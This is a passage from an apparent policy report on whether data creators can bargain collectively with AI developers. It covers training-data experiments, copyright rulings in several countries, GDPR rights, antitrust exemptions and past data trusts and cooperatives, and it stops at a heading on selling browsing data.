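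The models in the table also differ in design, so Kandpal and colleagues compared smaller models that were identical except for their training data. The model trained on openly licensed text averaged 40.8, while the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7. That gap of about three points is probably the better estimate of the quality a developer would lose by giving up unlicensed text.

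Quantity is a harder limit. After filtering, the collection held roughly 460 billion tokens of text. To train on 1 trillion tokens, the researchers repeated many of the better sources six times, and for the second model they went through the whole mixture twice. Qwen3 8B was trained on nearly 80 times as many tokens as the collection contains. Open text can therefore replace unlicensed text fairly well for a model like those of 2023, but nobody has shown that it can for a frontier model in 2026.

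People who publish under open licences also affect everyone else's bargaining position. Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia sites, which include Wikipedia, supplied 22 per cent of the mixture for Comma 1T. Their volunteers chose to share their work freely, which gives any developer a better alternative to a deal with a group that wants payment. This is another data externality, though many of the volunteers would presumably accept it because they wanted knowledge to be free.

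### Books with few substitutes

Both of those experiments used small models. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested six commercial ones. They selected 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, a collection of roughly 196,000 pirated books. They took up to 100 short passages from each book, hid a name in every passage, and asked the models to supply it.

Simply comparing books in Books3 with other books could mislead, because the books that pirates copy may also be the ones people discuss most online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year. Books3 contains many books from the early 2010s and very few from after 2020, probably more because of when the pirates were active than because of the books themselves. If models perform better on books from well-covered years than on similar books from other years, access to the full text is a likely reason.

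Jia and Nagaraj estimate that inclusion in Books3 raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of about 12 per cent, and that of GPT-4o by 2.3 points. These are relative gains of 23 and 21 per cent. The relative gains were 7 to 9 per cent for Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models, and the smaller Llama model showed no effect. Publication year could affect accuracy in other ways, for example if people wrote more online about books from the 2010s, but controlling for the number of reviews each book had changed the results little.

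The gains were larger for less popular books. A model can learn about a famous novel from reviews and summaries, but the text of an obscure novel may be the only source about it. The estimated effect was negative for the most popular books, a result Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. They conclude that providers of unusual content should have more bargaining power.

The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the test measures memory of particular books. A model that cannot name a minor character may still be an excellent translator or editor. This is a fair objection to treating a 23 per cent gain as a gain in general performance. It also limits the conclusion about bargaining power. If few customers ask about an obscure novel, it can be irreplaceable but worth little to the developer, so its author can get very little by withholding it.

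### Data strikes

Researchers simulated organised withholding before generative AI became widespread. In 2019, Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen modelled "data strikes", in which users withhold their ratings from systems that recommend films. They found that these strikes could be effective and could strengthen an ordinary boycott. In 2021, Vincent and Hecht simulated users who gave their data to a competitor instead. In some cases, data from 20 per cent of users took a small competitor 80 per cent of the way to the larger company's best performance.

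The second result is only partly encouraging for strikers. If a fifth of the users' data is enough for most of a system's performance, a company may keep most of its performance when four-fifths of its users strike. Users may have more influence when they give data to a competitor that has little than when they withhold it from a company that has plenty. Film recommendations depend on each viewer's own ratings, so a striking viewer soon gets worse recommendations and may leave, whereas a chatbot can work well for a nurse who has never let anyone train on her messages.

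People could also agree to alter their data rather than withhold it, which might make a model worse but could harm the people who rely on that model.

### Valuing each member's data

Even a group with leverage needs a way to divide what it wins. Marginal contribution, the value lost when one member's data are removed, is a poor guide when members' data overlap. Suppose Ines and Jo each hold a copy of the same plant drawings, and Kim holds a set of photographs. The drawings are worth 6 to a developer, a second copy adds nothing, and the photographs are worth 4, so all the data together are worth 10. Removing Ines's or Jo's copy alone loses nothing, so their marginal contributions are both zero. Kim's is 4, which leaves 6 of the 10 unassigned.

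The Shapley value, from game theory, solves this by averaging what a member adds when they join, across every order in which the members could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Ines adds | Jo adds | Kim adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, Jo, Kim | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Ines, Kim, Jo | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Jo, Ines, Kim | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Jo, Kim, Ines | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Kim, Ines, Jo | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Kim, Jo, Ines | 0 | 6 | 4 |
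| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The values now add up to 10, and Ines and Jo share the credit for the drawings equally. This may be a fair way to divide a payment, but it does not measure what each could get alone. If they bargain separately, the developer can buy from whichever asks for less, and competition could push the price towards zero. They can get close to 6 only if they agree not to undercut each other.

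The method also rewards copying. If Ines submits a second copy under another name, three copies share the 6, and she collects 4 while Jo gets 2. A collective would need to detect duplicates before using Shapley values to pay anyone. Near-duplicates, such as two illustrators' drawings of the same daisy, would be harder to judge.

For large models, nobody can calculate these values exactly. Even with only the 30 sources of the Common Pile, a developer would have to train a model on every combination of sources, or about 1.07 billion models. Leaving out one source at a time would take 31 training runs, which is feasible for small models but extremely expensive for frontier ones. Fan and colleagues reduce the computation by starting from a partly trained model and varying the data only in the last stage, which gives an approximation.

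Some methods, such as influence functions, need less computation because they use a model's gradients to estimate how a training document affected it, without retraining the model. A gradient shows how a small change to each parameter would change the model's loss. Fan and colleagues warn that these estimates can be inaccurate, partly because a change in loss doesn't reliably predict how well a model performs real tasks. Kandpal and colleagues describe tracing a model's predictions to its training data as an active area of research.

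As of 2026, these methods still seem better suited to finding documents that may have influenced an answer than to calculating what a frontier developer owes each of a million writers. Checking those amounts would require retraining the model without the writers' work. A collective could avoid some of the difficulty by negotiating over a whole archive and dividing the money by simpler rules, such as equal shares or payment by use.

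### What a developer could use instead

A developer's most convenient substitute for withheld data is data it already has. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested whether OpenAI's models recognised text from 34 books by the publisher O'Reilly Media. GPT-4o scored 82 per cent on paywalled text, where 50 per cent means guessing and 100 per cent means perfect recognition. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on some of that text, though it does not show how OpenAI got it. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, founded the publisher and so has an interest in the result.

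A publisher can withhold its next book, but developers may already have trained models on its earlier ones. Unless the law gives the publisher some power over existing copies and models, its leverage depends on how quickly the old books go out of date. A manual for a programming tool may be useless in three years, while a book of daisy drawings stays useful much longer.

A developer can also train on synthetic data, which is text that a model writes. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because the developer can discard the mistakes. It works less well where only an experienced person can tell a good answer from a plausible one. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer thus obtains some of what the stronger model learned from people without dealing with those people. A collective that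 made a deal with one developer would therefore have reason to ask for limits on how others may use the model's outputs. The developer might well agree, since it doesn't want rivals to copy its model.

Both methods still depend on some human data, because the first model in the chain was trained on it. But the people who wrote that data cannot withdraw it by refusing to write more.

Better training methods could further reduce the need for new data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that, across 13 models, the loss fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and about 0.156 a year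 after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Losses on different text are not directly comparable, but the Chinchilla calculation gives a rough sense of scale. On the 2022 values, losing half the data would raise the loss by 0.035. A developer would need 19 months to make that up at the earlier pace, but less than three months at the new pace. At the new pace, a strike that only delayed a developer would have to be very large or very long to matter.

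The figures do not show how much of the improvement came from better methods, more computing power, or more and better data. Training on much more code would also have lowered the loss on code of OpenAI's models, and in that case the acceleration would be evidence that data matter more. Pachocki himself describes modern AI as mostly drawing on the intelligence gained by training a predictor on a very large body of data. Faster progress makes any one group's contribution easier to replace, but it does not mean that developers could do without human data as a whole.

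### The demand for fresh and expert data

Some data go out of date and somebody has to produce them again. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that this will keep people in work however good models become. They include a wide range of tasks, such as judging a model's answers, writing the standards by which others judge them, and handling cases the model gets wrong. In their model, this work builds up a stock of AI capability, and part of the stock wears out in each period as tasks, rules and tools change. In the long run, the proportion of all labour that goes into such work is

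$$s = \frac{\gamma\delta}{\gamma\delta + (1-\alpha)(r+\delta)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of capability that wears out each period, $\gamma$ is how strongly capability raises output, $r$ is the discount rate, and $\alpha$ is how strongly output depends on other capital. With illustrative values of $\gamma = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $r = 0.05$, the proportion is 6.25 per cent if a fifth of capability wears out each year. It is still 4 per cent if only a twentieth wears out, and zero if none does. The paper's own estimate is 5 to 7 per cent.

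The conclusion follows almost directly from two assumptions. The first, that capability wears out, is plausible because laws, software and medical guidelines change. The second, that only human work can restore it, is much harder to accept in 2026, when models already check a lot of each other's work. If a model could read a new medical guideline and correct its own answers, capability might wear out quickly without creating much work for people. The argument is stronger for unwritten knowledge, such as what a nurse notices about a patient before the test results arrive.

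Lasting demand for data also doesn't guarantee bargaining power for the people who produce it. In the basic version of the model, workers can move freely between jobs, so data producers earn the same wage as everyone else. In an extended version, people with scarce skills can earn more. This fits the market for commissioned data, where specialists already earn far more than people who do small online tasks.

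People who produce commissioned work have an advantage over people whose text has already been scraped, because the developer does not yet have the work they would withhold. If a radiologist refuses to write an explanation, however, the developer can ask another radiologist, perhaps in another country. A group would have leverage only if it included most of the people who could do the job well, or if training their replacements took a long time. Its leverage could also shrink as it worked, since the developer would keep each explanation it bought, and these might help a model produce the next one.

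Publishers of specialist archives fall between these two. Jia and Nagaraj cite reports that Taylor & Francis licensed more than 3,000 academic journals to an AI developer for about $10 million, or roughly $3,300 per journal, and that Wiley received about $23 million for one-time access to its previously published academic work. Developers evidently think such archives are worth paying for. But a publisher that sells its old articles in a one-time deal gives up much of its leverage over them, and one that expects to keep publishing research might do better to license new articles year by year.

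## Which legal rights can be bargained with, and may their holders act together?

A developer will pay a publisher for old articles only if it needs the publisher's permission, either because using them without permission would be illegal or because a paywall or other technical barrier blocks access. A group that wants to bargain therefore has to know what the law lets its members refuse and whether they may refuse together. Competition law generally forbids independent sellers from agreeing on a price.

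### Copyright and training

Training normally involves copying works into a dataset. As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, this is generally illegal without a licence unless an exception applies, and the exceptions differ between countries. In late 2026, the position is roughly as follows:

| | May a developer train without permission? | What can rightholders still charge for? |
|---|---|---|
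| United States | Unsettled; probably yes for a general-purpose model, if it got the works lawfully and nobody proves market harm | Access to the works, and use in a directly competing product |
| European Union | Probably yes for works it can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has opted out | Works whose owners have opted out, and some chatbot answers |
| United Kingdom | Not for commercial training in the UK, but it can train abroad | Training that takes place in the UK |
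| India | Yes, under an interim order that is now on appeal | Access to the works |

American courts decide whether copying is "fair use" by weighing four factors, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a general library of pirated books was not. The parties later settled. The ruling gives authors leverage over how a developer obtains their books, but little over whether it trains on them. Alsup also accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them, so a developer may be able to train on a book without the author's permission for the price of one copy.

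In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would usually be unlawful. The 13 authors lost because they offered too little evidence of harm to their market, which Contreras (2026), a law professor, blames on poor lawyering. The ruling left them with nothing to sell, but later claimants can learn from it what they need to prove. A collective could help them prove it, since figures on lost commissions from a thousand illustrators would be much better evidence than one illustrator's accounts.

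The two judges disagreed about a harm that closely resembles the imitation externality. Chhabria thought a model could hurt authors by flooding the market with similar books, even if it copied none of their sentences, which lawyers call "market dilution". Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. If higher courts side with Chhabria, illustrators whose clients switch to a model would have a legal claim to bargain with. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm, because that would assume the authors were entitled to the fees.

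The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the rightholder. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held that ROSS, a start-up, had not made fair use of 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at the legal research service Westlaw add to court opinions. ROSS used them to train a search tool that it hoped would replace Westlaw. The decision strengthens publishers of specialist databases against developers of rival products. It may do less for other rightholders, because ROSS's tool only returned passages from court opinions and generated no text.

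ROSS could have based its training questions on about ten million free court opinions. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that this counted against ROSS, because the court held that convenience does not excuse copying. But the free opinions would also have limited what ROSS was willing to pay Thomson Reuters for a licence.

The next big American ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September to decide on fair use without a trial, and that he has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), and several of the briefs argue against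 the theory of market dilution.

Until the courts settle the question, uncertainty gives rightholders some leverage. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of losing a case and would owe an archive $10 million if it lost. Avoiding that risk is worth about $3 million to the developer, even if a court would eventually have ruled that it needed no licence. A clear win for OpenAI would remove most of that value, and a clear loss would raise it.

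### Opting out in Europe

EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for "text and data mining" (automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information), unless the rightholder has expressly opted out. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written for a case between Google and Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, takes the provisional view that this exception covers AI training and does not unreasonably harm rightholders. An Advocate General advises the EU's Court of Justice, which has yet to rule.

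If they agree with him, the people who opted out are the ones with something to sell. A collective can opt out on behalf of all its members, as the French music society SACEM did in 2023. This probably doesn't affect copies that a developer lawfully made earlier. Like robots.txt, it probably also doesn't affect copies on other people's sites.

Szpunar treated the training questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The case mainly concerns the answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gives after retrieving news pages. In Szpunar's view, Google can infringe a publisher's rights if an answer lets people skip the article or if Google scrapes past a paywall, but anyone may use the facts (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Newspapers would then have more to sell when a chatbot answers questions about today's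 news than when a developer trains a model on last year's.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing song lyrics in its model and by reproducing them in answers (Hollich, *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*). GEMA, Germany's existing collective management organisation for music, won the ruling for its members. The ruling gives the most leverage to owners of works that models memorise, such as famous lyrics. It gives very little to an illustrator whose drawings were used to train a model that doesn't closely reproduce them. Developers can also try to reduce this leverage by training models that memorise less.

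In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also from November 2025, the High Court in London took a different view of what a model contains. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any training had happened in the UK. The British exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, which helps rightholders only when commercial developers train in Britain. Developers can train in another country and then offer the model in Britain, so British illustrators have little leverage unless developers want to train there.

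### India's interim order

In July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using material published by the news agency ANI. Srivastava reports in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news* that the court did not consider it an infringement to store news for training ChatGPT. The court relied on a "fair dealing" exception that covers private use and research. Verma, in *Has “private use” become an AI safe harbour?*, criticises the court for stretching this exception to cover commercial training. ANI has appealed, but for now Indian publishers can charge for access to their material, but not for permission to train on it.

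According to Thyagarajan in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court also thought that developing language models would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. This argument is much weaker against a single licence from a body that represents most publishers, so a working collective could undermine one of the reasons for denying its members a right to payment.

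### Rights over personal data

The nurse whose messages train a chatbot must rely mainly on data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her several rights, but each has a weakness as a bargaining tool.

| Right | What she can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Refuse, or change her mind at any time | The company can often rely on another legal ground |
| Objection | Tell the company to stop, if it relies on its "legitimate interests" | The company can continue if it shows compelling reasons |
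| Deletion | Require the company to erase her messages in certain cases | A trained model may keep what it learned from them |
| Portability | Take a copy of data she provided and give it to someone else | It does not cover what the company inferred, and the company keeps its own copy |

Companies don't always need consent to train on personal data. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users, who had not consented but could object. The right to data portability looks more promising for a union that wants to build something new. Members could export their chats and license them together to a smaller developer, much like the simulated film viewers who gave their ratings to a competitor.

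A union or trust can exercise some of these rights for its members. Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit body to bring complaints and court cases for them, and California lets people appoint an agent to send deletion and opt-out requests. Duncan notes that newer EU rules also allow intermediaries to help people use their rights and negotiate terms collectively. But people cannot permanently sign away their rights under the GDPR. If a union promised a developer five years of chats from a million members, any member whose consent the deal relied on could withdraw the next week, so the developer would presumably pay less.

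Individual rights are also poorly suited to data that is valuable for what it reveals about groups. Freedman, following the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relations between people whose data resemble each other. Data protection mostly covers the vertical relation. In the earlier example of two users with a correlation of 0.9, a user who refuses to sell prevents only about a third of the leakage about herself if the other user sells. She has no right to object to the rest, because it comes from the other user's data.

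Freedman gives the example of Crisis Text Line, a mental health service that used its conversations with people in distress to help market customer service software. One person could perhaps have asked the service to remove her messages, but the software would still have learned from everyone else's messages how to talk to upset people. Companies have more control over such collections than the people whose data they contain. Nobody formally owns the data, but contracts and trade secret law let a company stop others from using it.

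A union could negotiate contract terms that data protection law does not provide. Duncan's examples include a ban on certain commercial uses and limits on sharing anonymised data, which the law generally permits. This would help most where a company depends on the union for new data, and would do little where the company already has enough.

### When bargaining together is a cartel

In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended people too poor to pay stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices, even though each ran a small practice and faced a single powerful buyer. A data strike by botanical illustrators seeking higher licence fees would be very similar.

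It is less clear how these rules apply to chatbot users, who do not sell their messages as a business. A union that asked only for a shorter retention period would probably run less risk than one that set a price, although competition law can also cover agreements on terms other than price.

Labour unions have an exemption from antitrust law. American law has stated since 1914 that human labour is not an article of commerce, and employees may bargain together over pay. Data unions may not qualify, because it is unclear whether they sell labour or a product. In *Columbia River Packers v. Hinton* (1942), fishermen who owned or leased their boats had formed a union to bargain over the price of fish. The Supreme Court held that the labour exemption did not protect them because the dispute was between businesses over a sale. In 2022, by contrast, a federal appeals court let self-employed jockeys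 use the exemption because they wanted more money for their work.

An illustrator's finished drawings seem much like the fish, since both are products for sale. Explanations that radiologists write to order seem more like the jockeys' work, so people paid to train AI probably have the better claim to bargain together. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues proposed calling data "labour", but that label would not by itself persuade a court that somebody's old forum posts count as labour.

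The EU makes a similar distinction. In its 2022 guidelines, the European Commission said it would not act against certain collective agreements on working conditions by self-employed people who work alone and face a much stronger buyer. The guidelines exclude people who only earn money from property. They also make some allowance for authors' agreements under EU copyright law, which may help illustrators more.

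### Exemptions for people who sell a product

ASCAP and BMI, the two largest American music licensing societies, have licensed songs collectively under court-approved settlements with the government since 1941. Members can still license their songs directly, and a federal judge can set the fee if a society and a user disagree. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that a licence for a society's whole catalogue was not automatically illegal, because no single composer could offer such a product. A licence covering a million drawings could rely on the same argument. Congress has also allowed record companies and internet radio stations to negotiate certain royalties collectively, but only as part of a licence created by statute.

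Australia has a much simpler route for small sellers. Since 2021, businesses with an annual turnover below A$10 million have been able to bargain together with a customer after filing a short notice with the competition regulator. A group of Australian illustrators could use this exemption to share the cost of negotiating with an AI developer. But the developer could decline to talk, and the illustrators would need separate approval to organise a boycott, the kind of threat that gives a union most of its power.

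Australia's news bargaining code, also from 2021, goes further for news publishers. If the government designates a platform, registered publishers, alone or as a group, can require it to negotiate. If talks fail, each side names a figure and an arbitrator normally has to choose one of them, which discourages extreme demands. Publishers do not have to prove that the platform infringed their copyright, so a similar code for AI developers could give people bargaining power even where training without permission is lawful.

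The threat of the code was enough to make Google and Facebook negotiate, and the government had not designated any platform in the code's first three years. But in 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its Australian deals. After Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there, and it has avoided paying under that law. An AI developer that could manage without news might similarly respond to a code by removing news from its training data.

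European governments can support negotiation too. Italy requires platforms to negotiate with press publishers and gives its communications regulator a role in the talks. According to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*, Advocate General Szpunar thought in an earlier advisory opinion that member states had some flexibility to make publishers' rights effective and ensure they get a fair share of platforms' revenue.

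American states can shield a group from federal competition law if they clearly adopt a policy of replacing competition and actively supervise the result. This is called state-action immunity, and courts apply it strictly. In 2015, Seattle passed a law that let drivers for companies such as Uber bargain together. A federal appeals court rejected the city's claim to immunity in 2018, partly because Washington State did not supervise the prices. A state that wanted to protect a data union would have to review the deals itself. It would have more freedom with personal data than with drawings or articles, because federal law governs copyright.

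### The safe harbour that advocates want

Many advocates of collective bargaining in the United States want Congress to pass a safe harbour, a rule that protects a defined group from competition law under set conditions. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, first introduced in 2018, would have given news publishers four years to negotiate jointly with large platforms. Later versions excluded the largest newspapers and added arbitration. The Protect Working Musicians Act of 2023 would have let small, independent musicians bargain together with streaming services and AI developers, and refuse to license their music if talks failed. Neither bill became law.

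A safe harbour would remove the risk of prosecution but would not give members anything to sell. If Judge Stein rules that OpenAI needs no permission to train on newspaper articles, publishers with full immunity could agree on a price, but OpenAI would have no reason to pay it. The Institute for Family Studies' proposal for Data Rights Associations would avoid this problem because it would also oblige technology companies to bargain.

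### The case against an exemption

Competition authorities usually object to exemptions because groups of sellers raise prices, and buyers pass at least some of the cost on to their customers. How strong this objection is for training data depends on whether members' data are substitutes or complements.

Suppose two archives each sell a licence to many developers, and the most that a developer would pay for the data it needs varies evenly between 0 and 1. If the archives are complements, a developer needs both. If they are perfect substitutes, either will do. An extra licence costs an archive nothing, because data is nonrival. The standard economic theory of pricing then gives these results:

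| | Total price a developer pays | Share of developers that buy | Archives' joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, sold separately | 0.67 | 33% | 0.22 |
| Complements, sold together | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Substitutes, sold separately | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Substitutes, sold together | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |

When the archives are complements, selling together helps everyone, because an archive that sets its price alone ignores how a high price reduces the other's sales. Ten hospitals with complementary records therefore have a good case for an exemption. When the archives are substitutes, selling together earns them money but shuts out half the developers, who could have used the data at no cost to anybody. Botanical illustrators are closer to the second case, so the groups that gain most from acting together are also the ones that competition authorities have most reason to worry about.

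For work that does not exist yet, the objection is weaker than the table suggests. At a price of zero, illustrators whose only income was licensing would stop drawing, and a developer with monopsony power would pay too little even if the illustrators' work did not overlap. A collective could also charge small developers less, so that fewer of them went without the data. For drawings that already exist, however, a higher price mostly moves money from developers to illustrators, which may be fair but does not make the market more efficient.

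Large sellers could also take over an exemption meant for small ones. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by a group of legal scholars, warns that a rash decision in the Like Company case could push Europe towards licensing without resolving creators' consent or the division of revenue. A publisher that joins a bargaining group may hold rights to thousands of authors' work and owe them nothing from the deal. Publishers that meet to discuss AI licences could also use the meetings to agree on subscription prices.

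Lawmakers can limit these risks by excluding large companies, requiring members to pass on a share of the money, or letting a court review the price. A common safeguard is to let members also sell on their own, as ASCAP and BMI must. This protects buyers but weakens the group. In Dai and colleagues' example, the illustrators gained less from the intermediary if the developer could bypass it.

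## What happened when data trusts, unions and cooperatives were tried?

None of the data trusts, unions and cooperatives in this section appears to have won terms from a frontier AI developer, and most never tried. They collected health data for research, sold drivers' work records to local governments, or went to court to find out what data a company held on its drivers. They are therefore imperfect tests of bargaining over AI training data, but a union of chatbot users or illustrators would face many of the same problems.

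Five of them compare as follows:

| | Whose data | Money | Who it dealt with | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDATA, Switzerland | Health data of its account holders | Any profit goes back into the service | Medical researchers | Active in 2026 |
| Salus Coop, Barcelona | Health data that people share for research | Non-profit | Medical researchers | Operating in 2023 |
| Driver's Seat, United States | Work records of more than 5,000 drivers by the end of 2022 | Grants, investment and data sales | Local and state governments | Researchers at Princeton now run the app |
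| Worker Info Exchange, UK and Netherlands | Records that drivers request from Uber and Ola | Grants and litigation funding | Uber and Ola, mostly in court | Suing Uber in 2026 |
| Swash, online | Browsing data of people who install its plug-in | Sells data and pays users | Data buyers | Operating in 2023 |

### Health data for research

MIDATA's users keep their health data on an encrypted platform and decide for themselves which studies may use it. MIDATA's *My Data* explains that anyone with an account can also join the cooperative and vote at its general assembly. The members elect an ethics board, which reviews researchers' requests for access.

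MIDATA compares sharing data to donating blood and holds that its cooperatives work best without financial incentives. It therefore avoids two problems that a data union would have: working out what each person's records are worth, and members losing income when another patient shares similar records. Researchers also have a good reason to deal with MIDATA, because they can't scrape private medical records from the web.

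But the freedom MIDATA gives its users limits what they can achieve together. A study that needs 500 patients out of 5,000 who are eligible can go ahead even if nine in ten refuse, and its findings may reveal something about those who refused. An ethics board with the power to reject studies could block such a study on everyone's behalf.

Salus Coop, founded in 2017, supports non-commercial, open-access research on public health. Duncan points out that even a non-profit cooperative has to cover its costs, sometimes in competition with companies that use data in ways its members would not allow. Its managers also have a more complicated job than those of a company run only for profit, because some members may care most about privacy, for example, while others want as much research as possible.

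### Drivers who pooled their records

Driver's Seat began in 2019 as a cooperative for people who drive or deliver for companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. With drivers' permission, its app logged their hours, miles and pay from those companies' apps and showed them which work paid best. Users could become members, who were entitled to a share of any profits and could serve on the elected board, as Orchi explains in *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*. The app was free for drivers, and the cooperative sold aggregate data to municipalities, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). *Driver's Seat*, a profile by DRK Foundation, one of its funders, describes a plan to sell the data to state governments too, for uses such as planning and enforcement.

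This design gave drivers a reason to join even when few others had. Between September 2021 and December 2022, the number of users rose from 2,000 to more than 5,000, and drivers reported that their income had risen by an average of 13 per cent. This is weak evidence that the app raised their pay, because Orchi worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped fund the cooperative, and drivers who install an earnings app may already be trying harder than others to earn more.

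Driver's Seat gained users but still depended on money from foundations and impact investors. Its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory, last updated in March 2024, lists finding funding and competing for market share as its main challenges. The app now belongs to the Worker's Algorithm Observatory, a research group at Princeton University, and people who used it under the cooperative have to create new accounts. The app store listing, Worker's Algorithm Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*, says the app will always be free and invites drivers to contribute to research. It doesn't mention a share of profits or an elected board, so drivers seem to have lost their ownership of the organisation behind the app.

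Pooled records can also serve as evidence. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collects data from drivers on how much of each fare the platform keeps. Its developers built it with a drivers' organisation and report that the results directly influenced the wording of a state transparency law. That law can also benefit drivers who contributed no data, and no platform had to agree to a deal.

### Going to court for the data

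Worker Info Exchange wants to run a data trust for drivers. Its founder, James Farrar, won a UK Supreme Court ruling that Uber drivers should have workers' rights. Ride-hailing companies hold most of the data, but drivers use their right of access under the GDPR to request their records. If they pool these records, they can check how a platform sets pay, assigns work and decides whom to dismiss.

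Uber preferred to deal with drivers one at a time. In 2020, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, which works with Farrar's group, complained that Uber always blocked requests for drivers' data and "refuses to accept any collective approach" (Fortune, 2020). Uber replied that it worked hard to give individuals the data they were entitled to. The union also said that drivers couldn't get full access unless they closely specified the data they wanted, which is hard to do without having seen it.

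Dutch courts were more helpful. One ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to hand over more data. In Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, Farrar says the court also rejected the companies' argument that drivers were abusing their access rights by organising their data through a trust. The drivers appealed for more data and won again in April 2023. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the appeal court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithm's decisions. Uber did not comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

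Uber incurred those penalties for disobeying a court, so they don't show what drivers' data would sell for. They also came after years of litigation that drivers could hardly have paid for themselves. Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"* reports that the fund supported the case with a grant.

In September 2026, Farrar's group began a much larger collective action over Uber's pay algorithm. The claim covers about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*, but far fewer may have signed up. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that the claim also alleges Uber unlawfully trained the algorithm on drivers' past data. Uber rejects the allegations. Litigation Finance Insider reports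 that Innsworth Capital, a commercial funder, is paying for the case. Such funders usually take a share of any award.

Of the groups in this section, Worker Info Exchange has probably forced the most out of a large company. Its new case is about AI training, though the AI is a pay algorithm rather than a general-purpose model. But the group's power comes from court rulings. Drivers can't easily withhold their data, because Uber records it whenever they work. To stop supplying it, they would have to stop driving, as in an ordinary strike.

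### Trusts designed from above

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned to build a high-tech district on Toronto's waterfront and collect data from its public spaces. To reassure critics, it proposed a "Civic Data Trust" to manage this "urban data". In 2020, it abandoned the development, so the trust never had any data to manage.

The plan had a weakness that would probably have mattered anyway. Unlike members of a data union, who can threaten to leave, people crossing a street can't easily refuse to be counted by its sensors. The trustees would have had to protect people who had not chosen them, under a scheme first drafted by the company that wanted the data.

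The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, studied three possible data trusts in 2019 with support from the UK government. One would have pooled images and sound recordings to help fight the illegal wildlife trade, another would have tracked food waste, and the third concerned city data in the London borough of Greenwich. The pilots were short studies of whether a trust would be useful, and none set up a working one. They mostly dealt with how organisations could share data safely, not how the people it came from could get a better price for it.

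Duncan describes the Johns Hopkins Medicine Data Trust in the United States as a functioning example of a data trust. It governs how the group's hospitals share information with each other and with outside partners. The hospitals already held the records and needed rules for using them, an advantage the Toronto plan lacked. Patients who wanted to bargain with the hospitals would still need their own organization.

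### Selling browsing data

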